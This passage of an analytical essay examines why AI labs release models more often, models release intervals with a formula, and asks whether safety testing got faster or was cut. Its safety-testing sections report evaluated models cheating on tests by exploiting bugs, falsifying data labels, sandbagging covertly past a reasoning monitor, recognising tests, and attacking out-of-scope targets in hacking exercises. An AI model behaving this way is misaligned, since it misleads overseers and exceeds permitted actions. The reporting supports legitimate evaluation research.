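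In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how many months, on average, each company took to beat its own best score on each benchmark. They needed this figure to set a realistic reporting delay in a computer simulation of how AI companies, testers and customers influence one another. They used 20 benchmarks, after leaving out four whose scores reflect variants and continuous updates more than major releases. For three benchmarks that the best models had nearly maxed out, they ignored results from after the last real advance.

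| Company | Median months between advances | Advances observed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 127 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 117 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 23 |
| Google | 3.58 | 74 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 47 |

*Figures from Dave and colleagues, for 2023 to 2026.*

OpenAI and Anthropic typically beat their own record on a given benchmark every 78 to 88 days. In 2026 both companies launched something about once a month. If the gap between records was still about that long, only about one launch in three set a company record on any given benchmark. This is partly because some launches were cheaper models (Sonnet, Haiku, Terra and Luna), which the companies don't build to beat their flagships. Meta's long gap is partly due to missing data, since it has results on only 9 of the 20 benchmarks. The figures also pool about three years and count any increase, however small, so they don't show whether records became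 more frequent.

Counting only the models that took the overall lead allows a comparison over time. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for a year, until February 2024. Between then and June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 new leaders, starting with Claude 3 Opus, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Averaging the latest five gaps between these leaders gives a much gentler trend than Keenable found using the same method on a different index.

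| Index | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable's source | 147 days | 16 days | 28 days |
| Epoch AI's index | 58 days | 48 days | 41 days |

*Average of the latest five gaps between benchmark leaders.*

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the average includes GPT-4's long time as the top model. Keenable's figure for the end of 2024 covers five gaps averaging 147 days, or about two years in total, so it includes most or all of that time. On Epoch AI's index, five models had already followed Claude 3 Opus to the top by December 2024, so the average excludes GPT-4's lead.

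Epoch AI's dates are the better guide, because Keenable relied on an automated search. By Epoch AI's dates, the gap between leaders shrank by 30% in a year and a half, much less than release intervals did. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, such as GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.

### Whether progress itself became faster

Dividing the same progress into more releases would shrink the steps without changing how quickly models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress itself sped up, using four measures:

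- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the time horizon calculated by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that rises toward infinity, and checked how well each predicted later scores. Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, worked best overall. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

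Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not prepared them for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster even when it isn't. Suppose capability inside companies rises steadily by 12 points a year. If a new model comes out every four months, each one is 4 points better than the last, and the best public model is on average 2 points behind what the companies could release. If models come out monthly, the average lag is half a point. While companies switch from the first schedule to the second, the best public score therefore rises 1.5 points more than capability inside the companies does, which looks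 like an acceleration on a chart of public scores.

Epoch AI guards against this with daily interpolation. It draws a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and takes a score for every day from that line. In the example, monthly releases would only add points to the line already drawn through the four-monthly releases, without changing its slope. Epoch AI also ran the analysis on record-setting models alone, on numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on the best score available each day. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

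Interpolation doesn't correct for every effect of release policy. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months after training. If companies later shortened that delay, public scores would have jumped above their earlier trend. But that could happen only once, so it might explain part of the initial jump but not a steeper trend that has lasted two years.

Estimates of the size and date of the change vary. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that growth on the Capabilities Index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. The September 2026 update puts the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A 3-point gain takes 78 days at the faster rate and six months at the slower one.

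Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Companies have worked hard to improve models in these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

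### What naming can account for

The rate of progress doubled in 2024, which rules out the possibility that only the version names changed. But progress has shown little sign of speeding up again since then. Epoch AI finds that a straight line fits the best scores well from 2024 until June 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic's release interval kept falling, while OpenAI's fell in 2025 and then leveled off. Most of the later shortening therefore came from dividing progress into smaller releases.

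A release can bring a small improvement without its name being inflated. Opus 4.7 gained about 1 point, but Anthropic still had to train, test and deploy it. Naming inflation explains such a launch only if the company would once have shipped the same change without a new version number. OpenAI regularly did that in 2024, so naming is a good explanation for much of the rise in its launches in 2025. Epoch AI's table lists only one unnumbered update from Anthropic in 2024. Most of Anthropic's extra launches since then are models it would not have released at all under its old schedule.

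## What each explanation predicts

Anthropic may have launched more models because waiting began to hurt the company more, because releasing became easier, or because improvements arrived faster. Release dates and benchmark scores can reveal faster research, but they can't show whether either of the other two changes happened.

### A formula for the release interval

The calculation below is an illustration made for this comparison, and there is no evidence that any company plans its launches this way. It extends the earlier formula *T* = √(2*F*/*c*), in which *F* is the cost of a release and *c* is how quickly the daily cost of waiting grows. That growth depends on two quantities:

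- *g* is the capability a company gains each day, in points on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *v* is the cost of holding back one point for one day, whether in customers, investment or missed lessons.

After *t* days without a release, the company has *gt* points of unreleased improvement, and holding them back costs *vgt* that day. The daily cost of waiting therefore grows by *vg* each day, so *c* = *vg*, and the average daily loss is

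*F*/*T* + *vgT*/2.

The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*F*/(*vg*)).

The capability step is the improvement that accumulates between launches, *gT*. Substituting the best interval gives

*gT* = √(2*Fg*/*v*).

Competition raises *v*, cheaper updates lower *F*, and faster research raises *g*. Better post-training probably lowered *F* and raised *g* at the same time.

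Iterative deployment also raises *v*, because a company that holds back a model delays learning from the model's users. But under this policy the company waits at least the learning time *L* between releases, even when the formula gives a shorter interval. Naming inflation changes only how many launches an outsider counts.

| Change | Interval | Capability step |
|---|---|---|
| *v* becomes four times as large | Halves | Halves |
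| *F* falls to a quarter | Halves | Halves |
| *g* becomes four times as large | Halves | Doubles |
| *g* doubles and the company keeps its steps the same size | Halves | Unchanged |
| Twice as many updates get a new name | Halves on paper | Halves on paper |

*Five ways to halve the release interval.*

When research speeds up, a company uses the extra progress both to launch sooner and to put more into each launch, so the steps between models get larger. Shorter intervals with smaller steps therefore point to competition, easier releases or a change in what companies call a new model.

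Segreto recommends watching the interval and the step together, and would treat a shrinking interval with a steady step as proof that progress is compounding. The formula supports reading them together, but faster research alone would not shorten the interval and keep the step steady. If the interval halves and the step stays the same, *g* has doubled and *F*/*v* has halved.

### The numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI

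Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, or 0.038 points a day. At that rate, Anthropic's mean interval of 116 days between releases in 2024 corresponds to a gain of 4.4 points per release, and its mean interval of 29 days in the first half of 2026 corresponds to a gain of 1.1 points.

Rearranging the formula gives *F*/*v* = *gT*²/2, which expresses the cost of a release in point-days. A value of 100 means one release costs as much as holding back one point for 100 days.

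| Company and period | Mean interval | Step at 14 points a year | *F*/*v* in point-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 116 days | 4.4 points | 258 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 55 days | 2.1 points | 58 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 29 days | 1.1 points | 16 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 103 days | 4.0 points | 203 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 52 days | 2.0 points | 52 |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | 35 days | 1.3 points | 23 |

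*Calculated from Segreto's intervals, assuming steady progress.*

But the rate of progress changed during the period. If *g* doubles while the interval falls to a quarter, *F*/*v* has to fall only eightfold instead of sixteenfold, because 2 × (1/4)² = 1/8. Epoch AI's rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. If that rate applied to Anthropic throughout 2024, its steps that year averaged 1.9 points, and *F*/*v* then fell about sevenfold, from 111 point-days to 16. Under the same assumption, OpenAI's *F*/*v* fell 3.7-fold.

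Faster research alone could not have produced the current pace. A rise in progress from 6 to 14 points a year would have cut Anthropic's interval from 116 days to 76 and increased its steps from 1.9 points to 2.9. Because the effects of *g* and *F*/*v* multiply, their shares of the shortening can reasonably be measured with logarithms. By that measure, faster research explains about 30% of the shortening at Anthropic since 2024 and about 40% at OpenAI. These shares are probably too high, because progress had already sped up by the end of 2024, after reasoning models arrived in September. They also rely on an index of the best models from all companies, and a single company may improve faster or slower than the index.

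The predictions can be checked within a single tier because Epoch AI's table gives scores and dates for seven of Anthropic's Opus models, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026.

| Period | Mean interval | Mean step | Gain per year | *F*/*v* in point-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | 86 days | 4.0 points | 17 points | 172 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | 56 days | 2.2 points | 14 points | 62 |

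*Three intervals in each period.*

The interval shortened by about a third although the Opus models did not improve faster. If the errors in the scores are independent, the gain in the second period could be anywhere from 7 to 21 points a year. Even 21 is far below the 34 points a year that a doubling would require. So for Opus, either each release took fewer resources or delaying one did the company more harm.

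All these values of *F*/*v* are also rough because a company loses little by missing its best interval. If it releases every *kT* days instead of every *T* days, its average loss is (*k* + 1/*k*)/2 times the minimum, so waiting twice as long as the best interval raises the loss by only 25%. A company could follow such a schedule for years without noticing that it was too slow, and an estimate of *F*/*v* from its release dates would be four times too high. Moving one launch by a few days adds almost nothing to the loss, so companies can easily time launches to match or avoid a rival's.

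### Why dates and scores are not enough

An outsider can observe the interval *T* and the step *s*, and from them calculate the speed of research, *g* = *s*/*T*, and the ratio *F*/*v* = *sT*/2, but not *F* and *v* separately. If both doubled, the company would release at the same times and with the same improvements. A sevenfold fall in *F*/*v* at Anthropic could therefore mean that the cost of waiting rose sevenfold, that the cost of releasing fell to a seventh, or that both changed by factors whose product is seven.

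Evidence about *v* has to come from customers. The six-week half-life that Cawley reported for models on Vercel's gateway means that a model loses about 1.6% of its remaining traffic each day. That figure includes traffic moving to the developer's own newer models, so it is an upper limit on what the developer loses to rivals. Calculating *v* would also require knowing how much faster customers leave for each point by which a model falls behind, which no public data measure.

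Evidence about *F*, the cost of preparing one release, has to come from companies' budgets. The closest public figures are estimates of total research spending and the snapshot of computing use that Anthropic published in September. Neither shows that cost separately.

Even *g* is hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If a point on Epoch AI's index represents four times as much real improvement in 2026 as in 2024, a 1.1-point step now is as large as a 4.4-point step then. In that case, steps would not have shrunk as they appear to have, research would have become four times as fast, and the same release dates would have a different explanation. Researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan points out, but it leaves out reinforcement learning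 and so cannot replace a capability index here.

A future doubling of *g* would test the formula. If *g* doubles and nothing else changes, Anthropic's interval should fall from 29 days to about three weeks, and its average step should rise from 1.1 points to 1.6. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards), it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

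Outsiders cannot yet check the company's judgment about *g* in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Both organizations remained very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

### A theory without rivals

The formula treats all releases alike. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) distinguishes small releases from large ones, and tries to explain why AI companies release nothing for a while, issue a series of small updates, pause again and then make a big change. It uses real options theory, which studies when a company should make an investment that it can postpone.

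In the theory, a company privately observes the state of its product, a number *z* that stands for technical quality and reputation. This number drifts and fluctuates at random. The company can reset it in two ways:

- A patch is cheap and easy to undo. Examples are a round of fine-tuning, a faster response time or a lower price.
- A pivot costs more and is harder to reverse. Examples are a new base model or a large rewrite of the system.

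Since each reset has a fixed cost, the company does best by waiting to patch until *z* falls to a lower limit and to pivot until *z* rises to an upper one. In Buhai's simplest examples, higher fixed costs move the limits further apart and make each reset larger. In the release formula, the step √(2*Fg*/*v*) also grows with the fixed cost *F*. A company whose patches become cheaper should make smaller patches more often.

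The company also controls how often it publishes test results and other technical news, and it announces a short quiet period near each limit. Buyers' opinion of the product moves predictably during this period, and Buhai proves that the company then always acts at the limit instead of sometimes waiting. Buyers adopt the product once their opinion is high enough.

Buhai derives five predictions and specifies what would count against each of them:

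- A company publishes less just before a major release, and its published results vary less. Steady or rising publication would contradict this.
- Performance after releases clusters around two levels, one for patches and one for pivots. A single cluster would contradict this.
- Debt does not affect the timing of patches that are easy to undo, though it may affect the timing of pivots. A clear link between debt and the timing of such patches would contradict this.
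- Patches bunch together after a major release and not before it. Equal bunching on both sides would contradict this.
- A deeper silence before a release produces a sharper jump in adoption. Similar adoption after deep and shallow silences would contradict this.

Buhai has not tested the predictions, but describes how to do so with monthly counts of companies' own release notes, evaluation reports and safety notices. As a rough first check, OpenAI's launch dates give mixed results. The company launched nothing for eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra, then made four launches in eleven weeks, much as the theory predicts. But GPT-5.1 came about 14 weeks after GPT-5. Updates also did not bunch together after GPT-5.5, which probably had a new base model. It came seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 followed eleven weeks later. Launches are only part of what Buhai would count, and some of those after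 Astra were cheaper tiers that are hard to place in either category.

The theory covers one company, its buyers, its lenders and whoever takes over the company if it defaults, but no rivals. Buhai leaves games between several companies, including pressure to imitate one another, for later work. The proposed data analysis includes rivals only to check that events elsewhere in the industry do not distort the results. A burst of patches can therefore arise without a race, so it is not by itself evidence of competition.

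The theory does less to explain why releases became more frequent after 2024. It fixes the costs of patches and pivots and the rules by which *z* moves, so the company's average pace stays the same indefinitely. Releases would speed up only if patches became cheaper or *z* reached its limits sooner. Cheaper patches would fit the post-training explanation. But if buyers judge a product against its rivals, each rival launch lowers *z* and brings the next patch forward. Competition could then drive the pace without appearing separately in the theory, because Buhai treats *z* as random.

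In the solution, the company is also worth exactly the same just before a patch, when *z* is at its lowest, as just before a pivot, when *z* is at its highest. This is hard to interpret if a high *z* means a better product with a better reputation. The theory is more useful for predicting timing than for describing how companies decide to build a new model.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

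Dates and scores cannot separate *F* from *v*, so the most useful evidence is an event that affects only one of them. One company's launch date has no direct effect on what another company pays to test and deploy a model, so if a company brings a launch forward because a rival is about to launch, *v* must have changed. An outside event that delays one company but not its rivals would be even better evidence. If competition sets the pace, the rivals should slow down too, because they lose less by waiting. If cheap updates set the pace, the rivals should carry on as before.

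Testing time is harder to interpret, because both competition and better tools can shorten it. Smaller steps between models can too. In the calculations by Landolt and colleagues, a larger jump in capability calls for a longer head start for defenders, so a company that now makes smaller steps might reasonably spend less time testing each one. Comparing releases with similar gains accounts for this. If testing time has fallen across those releases, better tools are the likely cause when the company still runs the same checks, and competition is more likely when it has dropped some.

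Smaller releases save money on testing if testing costs rise more than proportionally with the size of the improvement, and the best interval between releases is then shorter. If testing instead costs a fixed amount for each point of improvement, the company pays the same total however it divides the improvement among releases, so this cost doesn't affect the best interval. Only costs that recur with every launch, such as standard safety tests and marketing, discourage frequent releases.

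The formula leaves out finished models that a company keeps to itself. It assumes that the company has no unreleased improvement on launch day. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, its best internal model was 6.9 points ahead on the company's own version of the index. If those points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, that is roughly six months of progress. The competition explanation predicts that companies release such models sooner when a rival pulls ahead.

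More releases mean more chances for mistakes, so faults need to be counted per release. If competition has led companies to cut testing, each release should have more faults than before. Better testing tools should keep the fault rate level or lower it. A company that follows iterative deployment should also avoid repeating faults it has had time to correct.

| Observation | Competition | Iterative deployment | Post-training and cheaper updates | Naming inflation | Public data? |
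|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Shrinks with the interval | Stays level if the policy fixes the step | Shrinks if only costs fall, grows if only research speeds up | Shrinks on paper, while large improvements come no more often | Yes, with wide error margins |
| Cost per release | Need not fall | Need not fall | Falls | Low for the extra releases | Partly, as estimates of total spending |
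| Testing time for similar steps | Falls as companies drop checks | Leaves time to learn from the last release | Falls with the same checks | No change | Partly, where companies describe their tests |
| Response to rivals' dates | Launches move and extra releases follow | None | None | None, unless companies use new names for publicity | Launch dates are public, plans are mostly not |
| Finished models held back | Shorter holds, especially when a rival leads | Holds until lessons are in place | Shorter holds, whatever rivals do | No change | Rarely, when a company discloses them |
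| Faults after launch | More per release | Fewer repeated faults | No more per release | Few from renamed minor updates | Partly, with no complete count |

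## Whether safety testing became faster or was cut short

A company that releases a model every month also has to test one every month. Better tools can shorten testing, but so can pressure to release before competitors. The number of days spent testing is therefore weak evidence of which happened, unless there is also a record of which checks testers ran and whether the checks finished in time to affect the release.

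Testing can take less time without losing coverage because computers can do much of it in parallel. Suppose people need *h* days for work that has to happen in sequence, and automated tests need *w* days on one machine. With *n* machines, testing takes

*h* + *w*/*n* days.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of the automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 chip-hours, which gives an idea of the size of *w*. That work would take one chip about 23 years, but 10,000 chips could finish it in about 20 hours. More chips do not reduce *h*, which includes designing new tests, interpreting odd results, and repairing and retesting safeguards.

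### The 2025 reports about OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who said testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. Windows Central adds that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities two months into testing.

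The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. Brockman said OpenAI spent part of those six months trying out its computer systems with ChatGPT. OpenAI also had to develop tests for GPT-4 that it could reuse on later models.

The complaints about what the tests covered are more serious. OpenAI had committed to specialized tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, that require training the model further on custom data. It had run them only on older, less capable models, according to the newspaper's report as summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also tested intermediate checkpoints instead of the models it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

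OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain the shorter time, but not why OpenAI would leave the specially trained versions out of its tests of newer models. The company said no standard required it to test them.

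The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. People who run tests can see which checks are dropped, but they may not know why managers set a deadline.

### What outside testers had in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, four months after that report, and gave METR, an outside evaluator, access four weeks before the launch. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. According to Lucas Sato of METR, OpenAI received an interim report on August 1, which left it six days to act on the report before launch.

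| Model and launch | Outside tester | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks before launch | Did not assess alignment |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Test results, the model's reasoning and OpenAI's statements | Could not rule out a sudden jump in ability |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Tests before launch | Could not verify the final safeguards |
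| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (preview) | METR | Final checkpoint, a version without safety restrictions, and unedited reasoning | No reliable measure of time horizon |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days with a near-final version | Low rates of misbehavior were weak evidence |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited" time | Could not finish tests of Astra as an agent |

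*Selected outside tests of OpenAI's models.*

In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and extrapolated the trend in its time-horizon measure six months ahead. It concluded that, if the trend held, further development would pose little risk of the kinds it studied. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within those six months. This method suits frequent releases because evaluators do not have to start again with every model, but METR's conclusion depended partly on what OpenAI said about its training and the abilities it expected.

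By June 2026, METR's time horizon measure had become unreliable. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. For example, the model exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code containing the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. More days of testing would not have solved this problem, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on and long enough to challenge the model.

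Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with Astra. For two of them it had fast access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Even so, Apollo ran one test, a simulated research task, tens of thousands of times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In 20,000 further runs, the instructions explained the harm false data would cause, and Astra did not falsify any data.

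Apollo nevertheless judged that it could learn little about Astra's alignment from the low rates of misbehavior. Apollo had little time, and in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Running the same test another 30,000 times would not have helped. People need time to design situations that a model does not recognize as tests, and a company can't shorten that part of *h* by renting more chips.

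### GPT-5 and Astra compared

METR tested GPT-5 for four weeks, while Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which launched thirteen months after GPT-5. The two periods are not directly comparable because the groups did different jobs. METR studied what GPT-5 could do on its own and left alignment out, whereas Apollo looked for deception. Astra also had other outside testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization, tested Astra's knowledge of biology. Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking skills, and four private groups searched for jailbreaks.

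OpenAI's internal checks seem to have become broader. For Astra, the company replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given its coding agent and had the new model generate the last turn of each. An automated monitor then looked for 11 kinds of misaligned behavior, up from 6 in earlier tests. It flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can rerun a test like this on the next model with little staff time, which is consistent with matured deployment practice.

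More frequent launches make it harder for outside evaluators to keep up. Suppose one organization spent four weeks evaluating every launch by OpenAI and Anthropic. At the 2024 intervals of 103 and 116 days between launches, it would have had about half an evaluation in progress on average (28/103 + 28/116). At the 2026 intervals of 35 and 25 days, it would have about two, so it would need about four times as many staff even if neither company had cut its own testing.

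METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports made in partnership with companies in 2025 and two in 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It lists no separate report on Astra, although some of METR's work appears only in system cards. METR does not accept payment for evaluations, so more launches do not bring it more money for staff. It also carried out two broader risk-assessment exercises in 2026. It now proposes studies that do not have to fit into the weeks before a launch, covering companies' internal incidents, whether their AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up research.

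### Findings still open at launch

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 before its April launch. OpenAI then changed the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said that outside testers working for the company had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the changes worked. If a short delay would have let the institute check, competition is a plausible reason OpenAI didn't wait.

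A model can seem safer than it is if it deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI released Astra but concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing this covertly. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The same monitor caught nearly all cases with GPT-5.6 Sol.

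OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that the model respected security restrictions more often than its predecessor and that the evasion appeared largely when testers asked for it. OpenAI also added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions for outside users. These are reasons to accept the risk, but they don't solve the detection problem.

The UK institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. More explicit rules against internet access reduced this to 2 of 500. The simulation could not harm anyone, and Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake. At launch, the institute was still running experiments to find out how much that suspicion affected Astra's behavior.

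GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI noticed and reported this. In June, METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's comparisons, but it more often mentioned being tested and was harder to monitor. Either real improvement or better concealment could explain these results. METR argues that tests before release cannot distinguish the two without deep access to a company's internal systems.

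OpenAI may have rushed parts of the release, but it delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards, so it was not simply cutting testing to save time.

### Safety documents that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the first version experimental, although the public could already use it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier release. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* also lists GPT-4.1 as having no technical safety report.

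Some safety testing reports are now published sooner. METR's reports on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared more than a month after those models launched, while its reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on launch day. OpenAI also published Astra's system card on launch day, and added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to it the day they were released.

A shared document saves time, but each model still needs its own tests. Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreak requests for help with severe biological harm, while GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. A company that tested only its best model would have missed the cheaper models' lower refusal rates.

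A card published on launch day may also be unfinished. OpenAI revised Astra's card six days later to explain its alignment tests and their limits more fully. On September 22 it corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Readers who relied on the first version had less complete information, but the dated list of changes makes the corrections easy to find.

### Rules that take rivals into account

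Some safety frameworks let a company's response to a dangerous ability depend on what its competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. METR was still citing this version in June 2026, and the definition of Critical cyber capability that OpenAI applied to Astra in September matches this version's definition almost word for word.

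*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.2 by April. The new policy calls safety "a collective action problem" because catastrophic risk depends on several developers. It also dropped cyberattacks as a category. An earlier version had put off setting a threshold for them, and the new policy no longer says that Anthropic will set one, though the company still tests for these abilities. Google DeepMind states that its framework would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations offered similar protection.

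Such clauses are sensible in one respect, since strict limits on a company's own model prevent less harm if anyone can use a rival's equally dangerous model without safeguards. But the clauses also let competition directly influence safety decisions, and a company could use them without shortening any tests. Because OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, an announcement would be unusually clear evidence of race pressure.

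Frequent releases make these rules harder to apply. OpenAI considers marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, and each model adds little when releases are small and close together. A company might reasonably call a 3% increase in expected harm minor, but ten such increases in a row would raise the total by 34%. Two companies that each compared their new model with the other's latest could keep adding risk this way indefinitely. A fixed limit on total risk would avoid the problem. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds partly because differing rules put companies under pressure to match the weakest.

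### A threshold that needs three months between models

One of those proposed thresholds shows how a rule can fail when releases speed up. It addresses AI companies' worry that AI could accelerate AI research so much that safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI as a plausible cause. OpenAI's is progress equal to the improvement from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues suggest progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months as a minimum that all the companies could accept.

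Their first formula compares each record-setting model with the same company's previous one:

*r*ₙ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁) ÷ (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁).

Here *C* is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and *t* is the release date. A company crosses the threshold if *r*ₙ is at least five times the baseline rate *r*₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline comes from a fixed past period because a moving baseline would rise with progress and hide the acceleration.

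The three-month condition is meant to exclude short bursts, but a company that sets a new record every two months can never meet it, however fast its models improve. Anthropic's Fable launches in 2026 were 84 and 69 days apart, so they would not have met the condition even if only that tier were counted. The rule is most needed when research speeds up, but faster research also tends to shorten the interval between releases, which makes the rule more likely to fail.

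Anterola and colleagues repair the formula by going further back. They compare the new model with the one *k* releases earlier, choosing the smallest *k* that makes the gap at least three months:

*r*ₙ,ₖ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ).

They try this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026. Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compare it with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. The 16-point gain works out to 43.6 points a year. Their baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times the baseline rate, which is below the threshold.

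The repaired rule still depends on what a company chooses to release. Fable 5.2 scored about 9.5 points more than Fable 5, which came out 153 days earlier. That is 23 points a year, or 1.4 times the baseline. Anthropic's best internal model at the time was another 6.9 points ahead, and using its score would give 39 points a year, or 2.4 times the baseline. The second figure is too high, since Fable 5 also existed inside the company before its launch, and Anthropic may have adjusted its index between the two sets of scores. But the difference is large enough to matter for a rule based on release dates. Anterola and colleagues note that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold, and they would prefer to use the date a model became available internally. Outside auditors would then have to see unreleased models.

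### What companies would have to disclose

OpenAI's own safety tests have become more automated and in some areas broader, so better practice probably explains much of why they are faster. But outside testers sometimes had too little time to finish their work or check a fix. This is more consistent with competition, although no public record shows that a rival's launch set the testers' deadlines. Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic, whose release interval fell further, tests faster or tests less.

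Four kinds of disclosure would make the answer clearer:

- The number of days each group had with the final model, and the tests it ran in that time.
- The checks that a company ran on its previous model but not on the new one, with reasons. OpenAI already names some tests that it retires because recent models score too highly for them to be useful.
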